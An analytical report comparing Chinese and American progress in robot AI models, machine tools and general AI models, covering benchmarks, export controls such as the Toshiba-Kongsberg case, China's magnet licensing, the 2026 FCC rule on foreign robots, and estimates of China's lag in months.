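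Finally, developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations from one robot, and often on one task, because the same command moves different arms in different ways. This step is getting shorter. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can adapt to a new machine in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

Many humanoids run several networks at once. One model plans the job and passes each step to a vision-language-action model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). The walking controller below them has under 10 million parameters according to Frey and colleagues, hundreds of times fewer than PaliGemma.

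### Why data is scarce

Developers of language models could start with trillions of words that people had already written, but there was no such stock of robot movements. An hour of demonstrations takes more than an hour to record, because someone has to steer the robot the whole time, reset the scene and discard failures. The 1,800 real-robot demonstrations in RoboDojo add up to less than 18 hours.

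Simulation solves this problem for walking, but it works less well for hands. Chen, Chen and colleagues point out that simulators can't fully reproduce contact between objects, motor errors or sensor noise.

Still, a rival with money can buy a lot of data. Shanghai AI Lab trained its model InternVLA-A1.5 on 1.2 million robot episodes, according to topicqueue's *LeRobot v0.6.0 Adds World Models, Reward Models, and an Open GR00T*. If people recorded all of them, and each lasted 36 seconds like the average RoboDojo demonstration, that would be 12,000 hours of recording, or six people working full-time for a year. If resets and mistakes made the work take five times as long, it would need thirty operators for a year, who would cost $450,000 in total at $15,000 each or $1.8 million at $60,000 each. The robots would cost extra, but China makes the cheapest ones.

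Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, contrast American firms, which they think rely on simulated data, with Chinese firms that set up centres where people steer robots all day, such as XPeng's in Beijing. They give no figures, and the contrast looks too simple. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how Physical Intelligence, an American company, got its robots to insert keys and spread peanut butter by adding more demonstrations. Chinese local governments have also helped to pay for data-collection centres that several companies share, but it's too early to count these as an advantage without good figures for how much useful data they produce.

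### How many months behind?

Most of the dates below come from the reference lists of *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) and *vla-eval* (2026), two papers on testing robot models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

| Model | Developer | Released | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | Google (US) | July 2023 | no |
| OpenVLA | Stanford and others (US) | June 2024 | yes |
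| π0 | Physical Intelligence (US) | October 2024 | yes, from early 2025 |
| CogACT | Tsinghua, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and others (China) | November 2024 | yes |
| GR00T N1 | Nvidia (US) | March 2025 | yes |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence (US) | April 2025 | yes, from later in 2025 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Xiaomi (China) | February 2026 | yes |
| Spirit v1.6 | Spirit AI (China) | June 2026 | unclear |
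| FLUX 3 Action | Black Forest Labs (Germany) | 2026 | unclear |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Google DeepMind (US) | November 2026 | no |

CogACT followed OpenVLA by five months. The two have similar designs, since both add an output stage to an open vision-language model of about 7 billion parameters. Xiaomi's model came 16 months after π0, but that is only an upper limit on China's lag, because other Chinese developers had released models in between.

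By the summer of 2026, Chinese models had no measurable lag behind American ones among the models that outsiders could test. On 3 June Spirit v1.6 became the first Chinese model to lead RoboArena, a ranking based on real robots, as Feng (2026) reported in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*. It scored 1,924. A version of Cosmos 3, which the American chip company Nvidia had launched two days earlier, came second with 1,881.

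The lags are short partly because developers build on each other's work. *RoboArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the ranking, compared all seven suitable public models it could find, and every one started from PaliGemma or π0. One version of Nvidia's DreamZero model was trained on data from an AgiBot robot, and *DreamZero β Epoch 3 checkpoint* then fine-tuned it on RoboDojo's data from a Chinese arm. Nvidia itself built its Cosmos-Reason1 model on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-VL. Anyone can download π0 and build on it, whereas Kawasaki needed a licence to build on Unimation's robot in 1968.

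So these lags measure how quickly a Chinese laboratory can improve on others' work, not how long it would have taken to do that work itself. If American companies stopped publishing their models, Chinese developers would lose access to future ones but keep those already released, and they now have open vision-language models of their own to build on.

### Models from several countries on the same tests

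In RoboArena, evaluators at different institutions run two models on the same task and compare them, and the ranking converts the results into scores like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, Spirit's 43-point lead means it would beat Nvidia's model in about 56% of comparisons, which is close to a tie. RoboArena uses only one type of arm, so the result is weak evidence about two-handed work or humanoids. The ranking also does not include Google's closed models.

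Success rates are easier to interpret, but they often come from a developer's own tests. *LM-X* (2026), which introduces a model of that name, compared it with two American models on seven real tasks, with 20 trials per task. All three models adapted to each task using the same demonstrations. LM-X succeeded 73.5% of the time, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 50.7% and π0.5 36.4%. With 140 trials per model, gaps this large are very unlikely to be chance, but the choice of tasks and robots is a bigger concern. Three of the tasks ran on the Astribot S1, a robot from Shenzhen, and most of LM-X's advantage over Nvidia's model came from those tasks, where it succeeded 85% of the time against 33%.

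RoboDojo is better designed. It tests models on 18 real tasks across three types of two-armed robot, with ten trials of each. Three evaluators score every trial without knowing which model they are watching, and no company takes part in the official evaluation. But developers must release their model and code to get a verified result, so the verified ranking excludes the best closed models. All three types of robot are also Chinese-made.

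The widest comparison across countries is NVIDIA's ranking for its RoboLab simulation benchmark, which has 120 tasks, with ten trials per task for most models.

| Model | Country | Success rate | Parameters | Graphics memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | China | 57.1% | not given | not given |
| FLUX 3 Action | Germany | 42.9% | 7 billion | 69 GB |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | China | 39.9% | 6 billion | 16 GB |
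| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | United States | 36.8% | 16 billion | 40 GB |
| π0.5 | United States | 28.0% | 3.3 billion | over 8 GB |
| π0 | United States | 5.0% | 3.3 billion | over 8 GB |

(The table leaves out models whose home country is unclear, including the leader, AMP1, at 86%.)

The three-point gaps between the German model, HiDream's and Nvidia's could be due to chance, but π0.5, an American model that is 20 months old, clearly scores below all three. According to Nvidia, models rank in much the same order on this benchmark as they do on RoboArena's real robots.

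Older tests no longer separate the leaders. In one called CALVIN, a simulated arm receives five instructions in a row. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's model completed 4.80 of them on average, compared with 4.67 for FLOWER, a model from Germany's Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5

The most important closed model is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which only Google's robotics partners can use. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces it as DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks. Its success rate was 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, up from 0 on both for the earlier model, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (凤凰网, 2026).

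DeepMind also tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apptronik humanoid picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with 96% success. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or whether the robot kept up with the line, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out.

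A 96% success rate means one failure in 25. If that applies to each bracket, and the robot handles one every 50 seconds, as Figure's robots did at BMW, it would fail about three times an hour and someone would have to step in each time. That reliability is impressive for a humanoid but well short of what a car plant expects of a welding arm. The rate also doesn't show how large the American lead is, since no Chinese model has done the same job under the same conditions.

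### Language models that steer robots

In November 2026, general language models overtook dedicated robot models in the ranking from Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines the results of many robot benchmarks into one rating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second. Both control robots by writing code.

Playground measures progress by a model's odds of outscoring π0 on the same benchmark. The best models had odds of about 20 to 1 in early autumn, and Astra's are 104 to 1, so Astra should beat those earlier leaders about five times out of six. The odds had doubled roughly every five months for two years, and at that pace this gap would have taken a year to open. Since September they have doubled every five weeks, so it opened in 12 weeks. A follower three months behind can now be far behind in performance.

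Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. Across ten tasks, Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. But no model got all the laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack.

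Handling real objects is harder still. Playground found that the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot test, and that each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Astra and Fable both scored zero for manipulation in Robots' Last Exam, a set of workplace scenes that includes making milk tea and running a till, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). In Anthropic's experiments, language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

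So far, only two American companies have made the jump. Playground compared each language model's robot rating with the rating predicted from its coding skill. Astra and Fable scored far above their predicted ratings, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored close to theirs. Playground thinks the leaders fine-tuned their models for robots, which a rival could also do.

Chinese companies have done well at building systems around language models, such as SenseNova-RoboRSI, which leads the table above. In October 2026 a system from the Chinese start-up Manifold AI scored 46.58 on another test, RoboDojo-Agent, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 (雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* reports both scores). But such a system can run on someone else's language model, so a high score doesn't show that China's own language models are as good at steering robots.

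### What could make a lead last

A company with many robots at work could collect data that rivals can't, use it to improve its model and then sell more robots. This would favour China, if any country, but few of the humanoids that Chinese makers ship do factory work, and data from a robot repeating a dance does very little to improve a model's handling of parts. A few hundred robots doing varied factory work might produce more useful data than thousands used for entertainment, so having Mercedes-Benz and Toyota as customers could help their robot-software suppliers as much as Chinese sales help AgiBot.

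Rivals can't build directly on a closed model, but they can still learn from it what is possible. Open models have been close enough to the frontier that being unable to build on closed ones may not set rivals back much. Closed models that control robots through code are a more serious obstacle, because their developers can refuse to serve customers in a particular country.

Compute is a weak barrier for dedicated robot models. Developers rarely publish their training compute, but we can estimate it with a standard rule:

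operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token here is a small patch of an image or a piece of a word, and PaliGemma turns a small camera image into 256 of them. A dataset of 1.2 million episodes, each with three cameras and about 900 frames per camera, would contain about 830 billion tokens. One training pass over it would take about 1.6 × 10²² operations for a model the size of π0.5, which has 3.3 billion parameters. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 600 times as many. The largest language models are well past that threshold.

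A hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, would finish one pass in about five days and ten passes in under two months. This estimate excludes failed experiments and the training of the underlying vision-language model, which developers can usually download. Even if the computing needed were ten times higher, a few hundred chips would be enough, so limits on chip sales probably don't stop a large Chinese company from training such a model. The limits could matter for models that also learn to predict video, which tend to be larger, and for running many experiments at once.

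The success rates in RoboLab also suggest that model size is not decisive. Cosmic, which combines conventional motion planning with networks of about 350 million parameters, scored 42.3% and needs 10 GB of memory, while FLUX 3 Action scored 42.9% and needs 69 GB.

The computer inside the robot may be a tighter constraint. Balance and grasping need faster responses than a distant data centre can give, so the fast networks have to run on board. Robot makers mostly use Nvidia's Jetson modules for this, including Unitree in some versions of the G1. Models like π0.5 fit in the memory of the better modules, but DreamZero, which needs two data-centre cards with 80 GB each, does not. Feng reports that Nvidia announced a partnership with Unitree in June 2026, so Nvidia was still keen to sell. If it stopped, Chinese makers would have to move their software to other chips, which would take time. But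 Chinese firms already make driver-assistance chips for cars that do much the same work, and robot makers would have little choice but to buy from them.

General language models are the exception, because training them takes far more compute and the best ones run in data centres. If they keep outperforming dedicated robot models, China's lag in robot software will depend on its lag in language models, and chip limits will matter much more than they have so far.

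## Have trade controls slowed followers in robots and machine tools?

Governments restricted trade in precision machinery long before they restricted trade in AI chips. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept advanced machine tools from the Soviet Union and China, and some limits on China remain. They placed almost no restrictions on ordinary industrial robots. Chinese firms have therefore had to catch up in two related industries, one where foreign governments restricted the best products and one where anyone could buy them.

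### CoCom and the Soviet propellers

In 1949, Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept lists of goods that its members agreed not to sell to communist countries. By the 1980s the lists included any machine tool with three or more independent axes. The blades of a ship's propeller both twist and curve, so cutting them smoothly takes a machine that can move along several axes at once. A smoother propeller makes less noise, which makes a submarine harder to detect.

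In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links bought four such machines for $17.4 million from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across, with nine axes moving together. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the control computers. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines were a permitted two-axis model for a civilian plant, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials a similar story. Two of the machines were in place in Leningrad by the end of 1983. Four smaller five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, were running there by late 1984.

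Western governments learned of the sale only after the machines had been working for two years or more. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's account, the United States first complained to Japan in 1986. Japan rejected the charge three times before admitting it in mid-1987.

It is much harder to say how much the machines helped Soviet submarines. King's College London repeats an allegation that the machines made the submarines twenty times quieter, and gives estimates of the damage to the US Navy from $1 billion to $100 billion. Pentagon officials told the press that the submarines had become much better at evading detection (The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*). But the CIA analyst wrote that many people in the Defense Department were using and leaking the agency's findings to argue for more money for submarines. The Soviet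 navy had also started quieting its submarines before the machines arrived, and engines and pumps make noise as well as propellers. The machines probably helped, but I wouldn't put a number on how much.

The case is better evidence about the control itself. Soviet buyers would hardly have paid for an elaborate deception if their own factories could have built equivalent machines, so CoCom was limiting their access to technology they lacked. But evading the control took only one subsidiary, a few trading companies and some false paperwork.

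### China's five-axis machine tools

CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar now has 42 members, not including China. Under CoCom, one member could block another's sale. Wassenaar's members agree on a list of sensitive goods, but each government decides what to license. The list includes five-axis machine tools, which can cut a complicated part such as a turbine blade without anyone having to reposition it.

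*Critical Technology Assessment* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a study for the US Commerce Department, describes how the control worked in practice. Between 2001 and 2007 American exporters filed 217 licence applications for five-axis mills and grinders, for all destinations. The department approved 184, returned 30, mostly because information was missing, and refused three.

For exporters who applied for a licence, the control mostly meant waiting. An American licence for China took about three and a half months on average, and a third took five months or more. Swiss exporters usually waited two to four weeks. The United States exported 515 five-axis machines between 2005 and 2007, and only 12 went to China. American producers estimated that export controls cost them $95.8 million in sales from 2005 to 2008, mostly to customers in China and Russia, and German and French firms often got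 the orders instead. One company accounted for two thirds of that sum, and all of the producers had a reason to exaggerate. Still, the American rules seem to have done more to move Chinese orders to Europe than to stop them.

The low refusal rate understates how strict the control was, because some exporters had stopped applying for licences. Sun (2025), a Chinese commentator, argues that Western countries sold China only outdated machines, sometimes two generations old, which trapped the industry in a cycle of importing and falling behind. That may well be true for buyers in aerospace and defence, since licensing officers had the most reason to refuse sales to them.

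Chinese firms were building five-axis machines despite the controls. Watts and colleagues counted 20 that made mills or machining centres, and judged that China could match American machines in linear positioning accuracy. None of the 20 had received controlled American machines or technology under licence. Some had learned from foreign partners or bought foreign companies. The control covered machines, but it did not stop Chinese firms from buying the companies that made them. Beijing No. 1 Machine Tool, which produced machines with Japan's Okuma, bought the German maker Waldrich-Coburg, and in 2005 Dalian Machine Tool bought 70% of Zimmermann, a German specialist in large five-axis mills.

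The study recommended looser rules for mills but did not find enough evidence to recommend them for grinders. Wassenaar's list has since gained a precision threshold, so it covers only the more precise five-axis mills.

### How far behind are they now?

Chinese toolmakers matched the accuracy of American machines but did not capture the high end of the market. China made 37% of the world's machine tools by value in 2025, compared with 12% for Germany and 10% for Japan, according to Machinery Market. But *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025) found that the country still depended heavily on foreign companies for high-end machine tools. The trade magazine All About Industries puts the Chinese-made share of high-quality computer-controlled machines at about 20%, and reports that state media expect it to reach 60% by 2030.

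These shares depend heavily on what counts as high-end. Watts and colleagues quoted a Chinese newspaper report that imports had fallen to 10% of high-end machine sales, which would mean that Chinese makers had 90% of the market almost twenty years ago. That figure and the shares above can't refer to the same kind of machine.

Chinese machines also depend on foreign control systems. StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling* traced Chinese machine tools that had reached Russian arms makers despite sanctions, and found Siemens and Fanuc controls inside them. This resembles the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, but with a different middleman. StateWatch considers the makers of the control systems the only remaining point of leverage.

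There is no good estimate of the lag in years. Boullenois and colleagues found that 62% of the foreign firms they surveyed expected their Chinese competitors to catch up within five to ten years, but the survey covered every industry in the Made in China 2025 plan. Rhodium Group's scorecard grades high-end machine tools and robots together, so it doesn't help much either.

The restrictions may have backfired in the past few years. All About Industries argues that Western trade barriers greatly accelerated China's efforts to replace foreign suppliers, and that factories come under pressure to buy a Chinese machine as soon as a comparable one exists. This argument is less convincing for the whole period, because limits on machine tools go back to the Cold War and the big push for Chinese suppliers came only around 2015.

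### Catching up without export controls

The Wassenaar list covers robots only if they have unusual features, such as protection against heavy radiation or a design for handling explosives, so it leaves out ordinary welding arms. Arms are too imprecise for the work that worries governments. A good welding robot stays within about 0.06 mm of its path, while the machine tools on the list repeat a position to within 0.001 or 0.002 mm. Japan, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland have also made good arms for decades, so any control would have needed all four to agree.

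Chinese factories could therefore buy the best robots in the world, and local suppliers could learn from the foreign plants in China. Even so, Chinese robot makers took until 2024 to win half of their home market, and they are still behind in car plants, RV reducers and high-end servo motors.

A large part of China's lag in high-end machine tools would probably exist without export controls. If the controls were the main cause, the uncontrolled products should have caught up much sooner, and most of them haven't.

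The comparison is imperfect because making a good reducer takes precision grinding machines, some of which are on the Wassenaar list. But Chinese gear makers already buy most of their equipment from Japan, so the list evidently doesn't stop them.

### China's magnets

China has also refined its own export controls in recent years to gain leverage over critical technologies, according to China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network.

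Magnets are the most important example for robots. Compact servo motors use permanent magnets made with the rare earth neodymium, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep the magnets strong when the motor gets hot. China makes the great majority of these magnets. On 4 April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them.

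In May 2025, the month after China began requiring export licences for magnets, its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Elon Musk had told investors in April that the rule was affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. By August exports were back above the previous year's level, because officials had started issuing licences. In October China announced much broader rules, which covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, but suspended them for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month. The April licensing requirement stayed in place.

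The supply shock lasted about four months and ended because China chose to end it, since nobody can build a magnet industry that quickly. Drone makers had a similar experience on a smaller scale. When China sanctioned the American company Skydio in October 2024, Skydio had to ration batteries to its customers.

The United States has begun to restrict materials too. Thompson Hine (2026) reports a temporary rule that requires a licence to export tungsten scrap and shredded lithium-ion batteries.

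### The American rule on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to authorise most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots. It added them to its Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The agencies argued that networked robots could collect data on Americans or be remotely controlled by someone else. They cited, among other evidence, a security flaw that had exposed camera feeds and floor maps from thousands of household robots.

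According to *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the rule covers machines that move over the ground, operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) with their dock, and have a sensor, a data connection and control software. This includes humanoids, four-legged robots, warehouse carts, delivery robots and the larger household robots, but excludes fixed industrial arms, drones, road vehicles and medical devices.

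Shops can still import and sell models that already have authorisation, owners can keep what they have, and the rule doesn't affect federal purchases (FCC, 2026). A maker can also ask the Department of War for a "Conditional Approval", but it must apply by 1 January 2028 and submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment.

The exemption for existing models has limited value. Makers can issue security updates to these models until at least the start of 2029, but a hardware change needs a new authorisation. Humanoid makers release new models so often that one whose hardware can't change will soon be out of date.

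### What counts as foreign

The rule does not distinguish between China and American allies, though Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that lawyers widely understand it to target China. The rule does not cover a robot built in the United States if American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its parts, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Japanese and German parts count as foreign.

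That threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because American parts are expensive. Suppose a humanoid's parts cost $10,000 at Chinese prices and American equivalents cost twice as much. If the maker replaces a fraction x of the parts with American ones, then

American share of cost = 2x / (1 + x)

To bring the share to 65%, the maker has to replace about 48% of the parts, which raises the bill to about $14,800. To reach 75%, it has to replace 60%, which raises the bill to $16,000. This assumes that someone in the United States makes the parts, which isn't yet true of the motors.

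The test also has little to do with spying. Sidley points out that it ignores where a robot was designed. A robot could pass with a foreign camera, radio and software, as long as enough of its frame, battery and joints were American.

### The researchers' objection

Bethel and colleagues accept that the security concern is real, but object that the rule keeps out new models of robots that American laboratories depend on, such as Unitree's. Universities can afford few American alternatives. The FCC's rules have no exemption for academic research. Bethel and colleagues propose one for registered institutions, which would import small numbers of robots, keep them off outside networks, not resell them and report any security flaws. They add that people without access to foreign robots can't study them for hidden functions.

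They are asking for federal money as well as an exemption, so they have a reason to describe the problem as serious. But their point about timing is hard to rebut, because they expect a domestic supply chain to take about a decade and the application deadline is less than a year and a half after the rule.

They also consider it unresolved how the rule treats a company such as Boston Dynamics, which operates in the United States but belongs to South Korea's Hyundai. Sidley reads the rule as depending on where Boston Dynamics builds its robots and what share of the parts is American, not on who owns the company.

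Chinese makers were worried too, according to *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026). The direct damage to humanoids should be small, because most Chinese humanoids stay in China. Household cleaning robots, which China exports in much larger numbers, are probably a bigger loss.

### Tariffs

The FCC rule doesn't cover industrial arms, but tariffs could. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened a Section 232 investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Section 232, part of a 1962 trade law, lets the president impose tariffs on those grounds. The law gives the department 270 days to report and the president another 90 to decide, so a decision was due by the end of August 2026, though presidents have missed such deadlines before.

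A tariff on robot arms would raise costs for American factories but do little to stop them buying robots. A $100,000 installation that replaces a worker on $60,000 a year pays for itself in 20 months. If the arm accounts for $40,000 of the price, a 25% tariff on it adds $10,000 and raises the payback time to 22 months. The tariff would also do little to create American arm makers, because most arms in American factories come from Japanese and European firms that could pay it or assemble their robots in the United States.

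### What happened with drones

Small drones are the best guide to what the robot rule might achieve, because the United States began restricting Chinese ones earlier. Congress's defence law for 2020 barred the military from buying Chinese drones, and the government has been trying to build up domestic suppliers since. Bethel and colleagues describe that effort as incomplete in 2026, and warn that drones may become too expensive for fire and rescue services before an American replacement exists.

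In December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their main components, including motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers, to its Covered List, according to the legal site Mondaq. Because a drone can pass the 65% domestic-content test and still have a foreign motor, the government soon exempted drones that pass, along with those on a Pentagon-approved list. Mondaq reports that the exemptions were originally due to end in January 2027, and Sidley reports that the government has since extended them to January 2028. The extension would not have been necessary if American component makers had been ready.

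The restrictions may still tighten. Pillsbury describes a proposal to stop imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that already have authorisation.

The six-year record is disappointing, but it is only a partial test of import restrictions. Until the end of 2025 the limits applied mainly to government buyers, a small part of the market, and everyone else could still buy from DJI, the Chinese market leader. The robot rule covers private buyers from the start, so it gives American makers a better chance, though their customers will pay more.

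### How long did controls delay followers?

CoCom probably delayed Soviet propeller machining by some years. The controls held because the Soviet Union couldn't build the machines, few companies anywhere could, and all of those companies' governments had agreed to block sales. The delay ended in 1983, after one supplier cheated and the Soviet navy got what it needed.

Trade controls seem to have delayed China's civilian buyers of five-axis machines by months. If licensing adds three and a half months to an order, the factory stays three and a half months further behind the frontier. Buyers with military links may have lost years, though Chinese firms could still buy German machine tool makers and work with Japanese ones. China's lag in reliability and control systems is larger and more durable, but it is about as long in products that nobody restricted.

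China's licensing of magnet exports held up foreign robot makers for about four months. China could have prolonged the delay, because no other country could replace the supply quickly. But such controls give customers a reason to pay for mines and magnet plants elsewhere, so they probably work best the first time.

The import rules haven't measurably slowed any follower. China's robot makers sell mostly in China, and the rules instead make American buyers wait for new robots.

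## How far behind are followers in AI models, and what have chip controls done?

For most of 2026, Chinese AI models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, according to the estimates based on the broadest tests. Other estimates that year ranged from about six weeks to nine months. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to lengthen the lag by keeping the best AI chips out of China, a much bigger effort than its controls on machine tools. Chinese developers have far less compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) than American ones, but it is hard to say how many months of the lag the controls caused.

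### How Epoch measures the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of a model's general ability. A good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than a good score on an easy one. For each day since 2023, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, this lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

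In another Epoch AI analysis, the best open-weight models, which are now mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026.

Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models grew slightly, from three months to four. The earlier estimate covers almost the same years in which Chinese models averaged a seven-month lag, so the difference between seven and four doesn't show that China has cut its lag. The open-weight and Chinese lags probably differ because Meta, an American company, made some of the best early open-weight models, and because Epoch used a looser rule for open-weight models. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader unless the leader is better by a statistically significant margin. If Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag would be six months instead of four.

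In index points, the open-weight models were 8 behind on average. Points convert to months like this:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points the frontier gains in a year

The independent analyst scaling01 (2026) estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic has recently gained 25 points a year and OpenAI 14.3. Gaining 8 points takes just under four months at Anthropic's pace and almost seven at OpenAI's. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The same shortfall can therefore mean a lag of four months or twice that, depending on the pace used, and Epoch's four-month figure depends partly on its rule about ties.

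### Public and private tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. It judged the model to be about eight months behind the frontier, on a level with GPT-5. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's own published results would put the lag at about two months.

The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. Chinese and American models score similarly on familiar public tests. On a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The gap is wider on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, where DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%.

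Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by training on text that contains the answers, and Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which partly addresses the concern that an American agency might choose tests that favour American models. It doesn't settle which skills the list should cover.

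CAISI rates overall ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 rated 800 and GPT-5.5 rated 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7% of the time.

The next strong Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it roughly matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and that in cyber tasks it matched a model only four months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two Anthropic models that were at most two months old. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4.

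### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It came third in the general ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that it had overturned the usual view that China lags by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

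By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 lags by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' index. More than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese developers have worked on hard. The same calculation on Epoch's index, using preliminary results, gives 4.4 to 5.3 months. Uncertainty in Kimi K3's score widens that range to about three to seven months. Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

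*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It does not estimate the lag in months but found Kimi K3 well below the American frontier. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

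Kimi K3's lag also looks short because analysts measured it on the day of release. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese model is released, so a daily average like Epoch's will be longer than a release-day figure.

### Why a gap of 3% can still be months

Several well-known estimates give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)) and at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

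The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on where the scale starts. Adding a thousand points to every rating on a leaderboard would shrink the gap without changing any model. In late April 2026, the best Chinese model scored 5% below the best American one on Epoch's index, while the gap on CAISI's scale that same week was 37%. The fall from 15% to 3% in Bloomberg's series probably reflects real progress, since the method presumably stayed the same, but a 3% gap can't be converted into a lag in months.

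| Estimate | Date | Lag | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (4 to 14) | Broad index, daily average |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) | Broad index, ties count as caught up |
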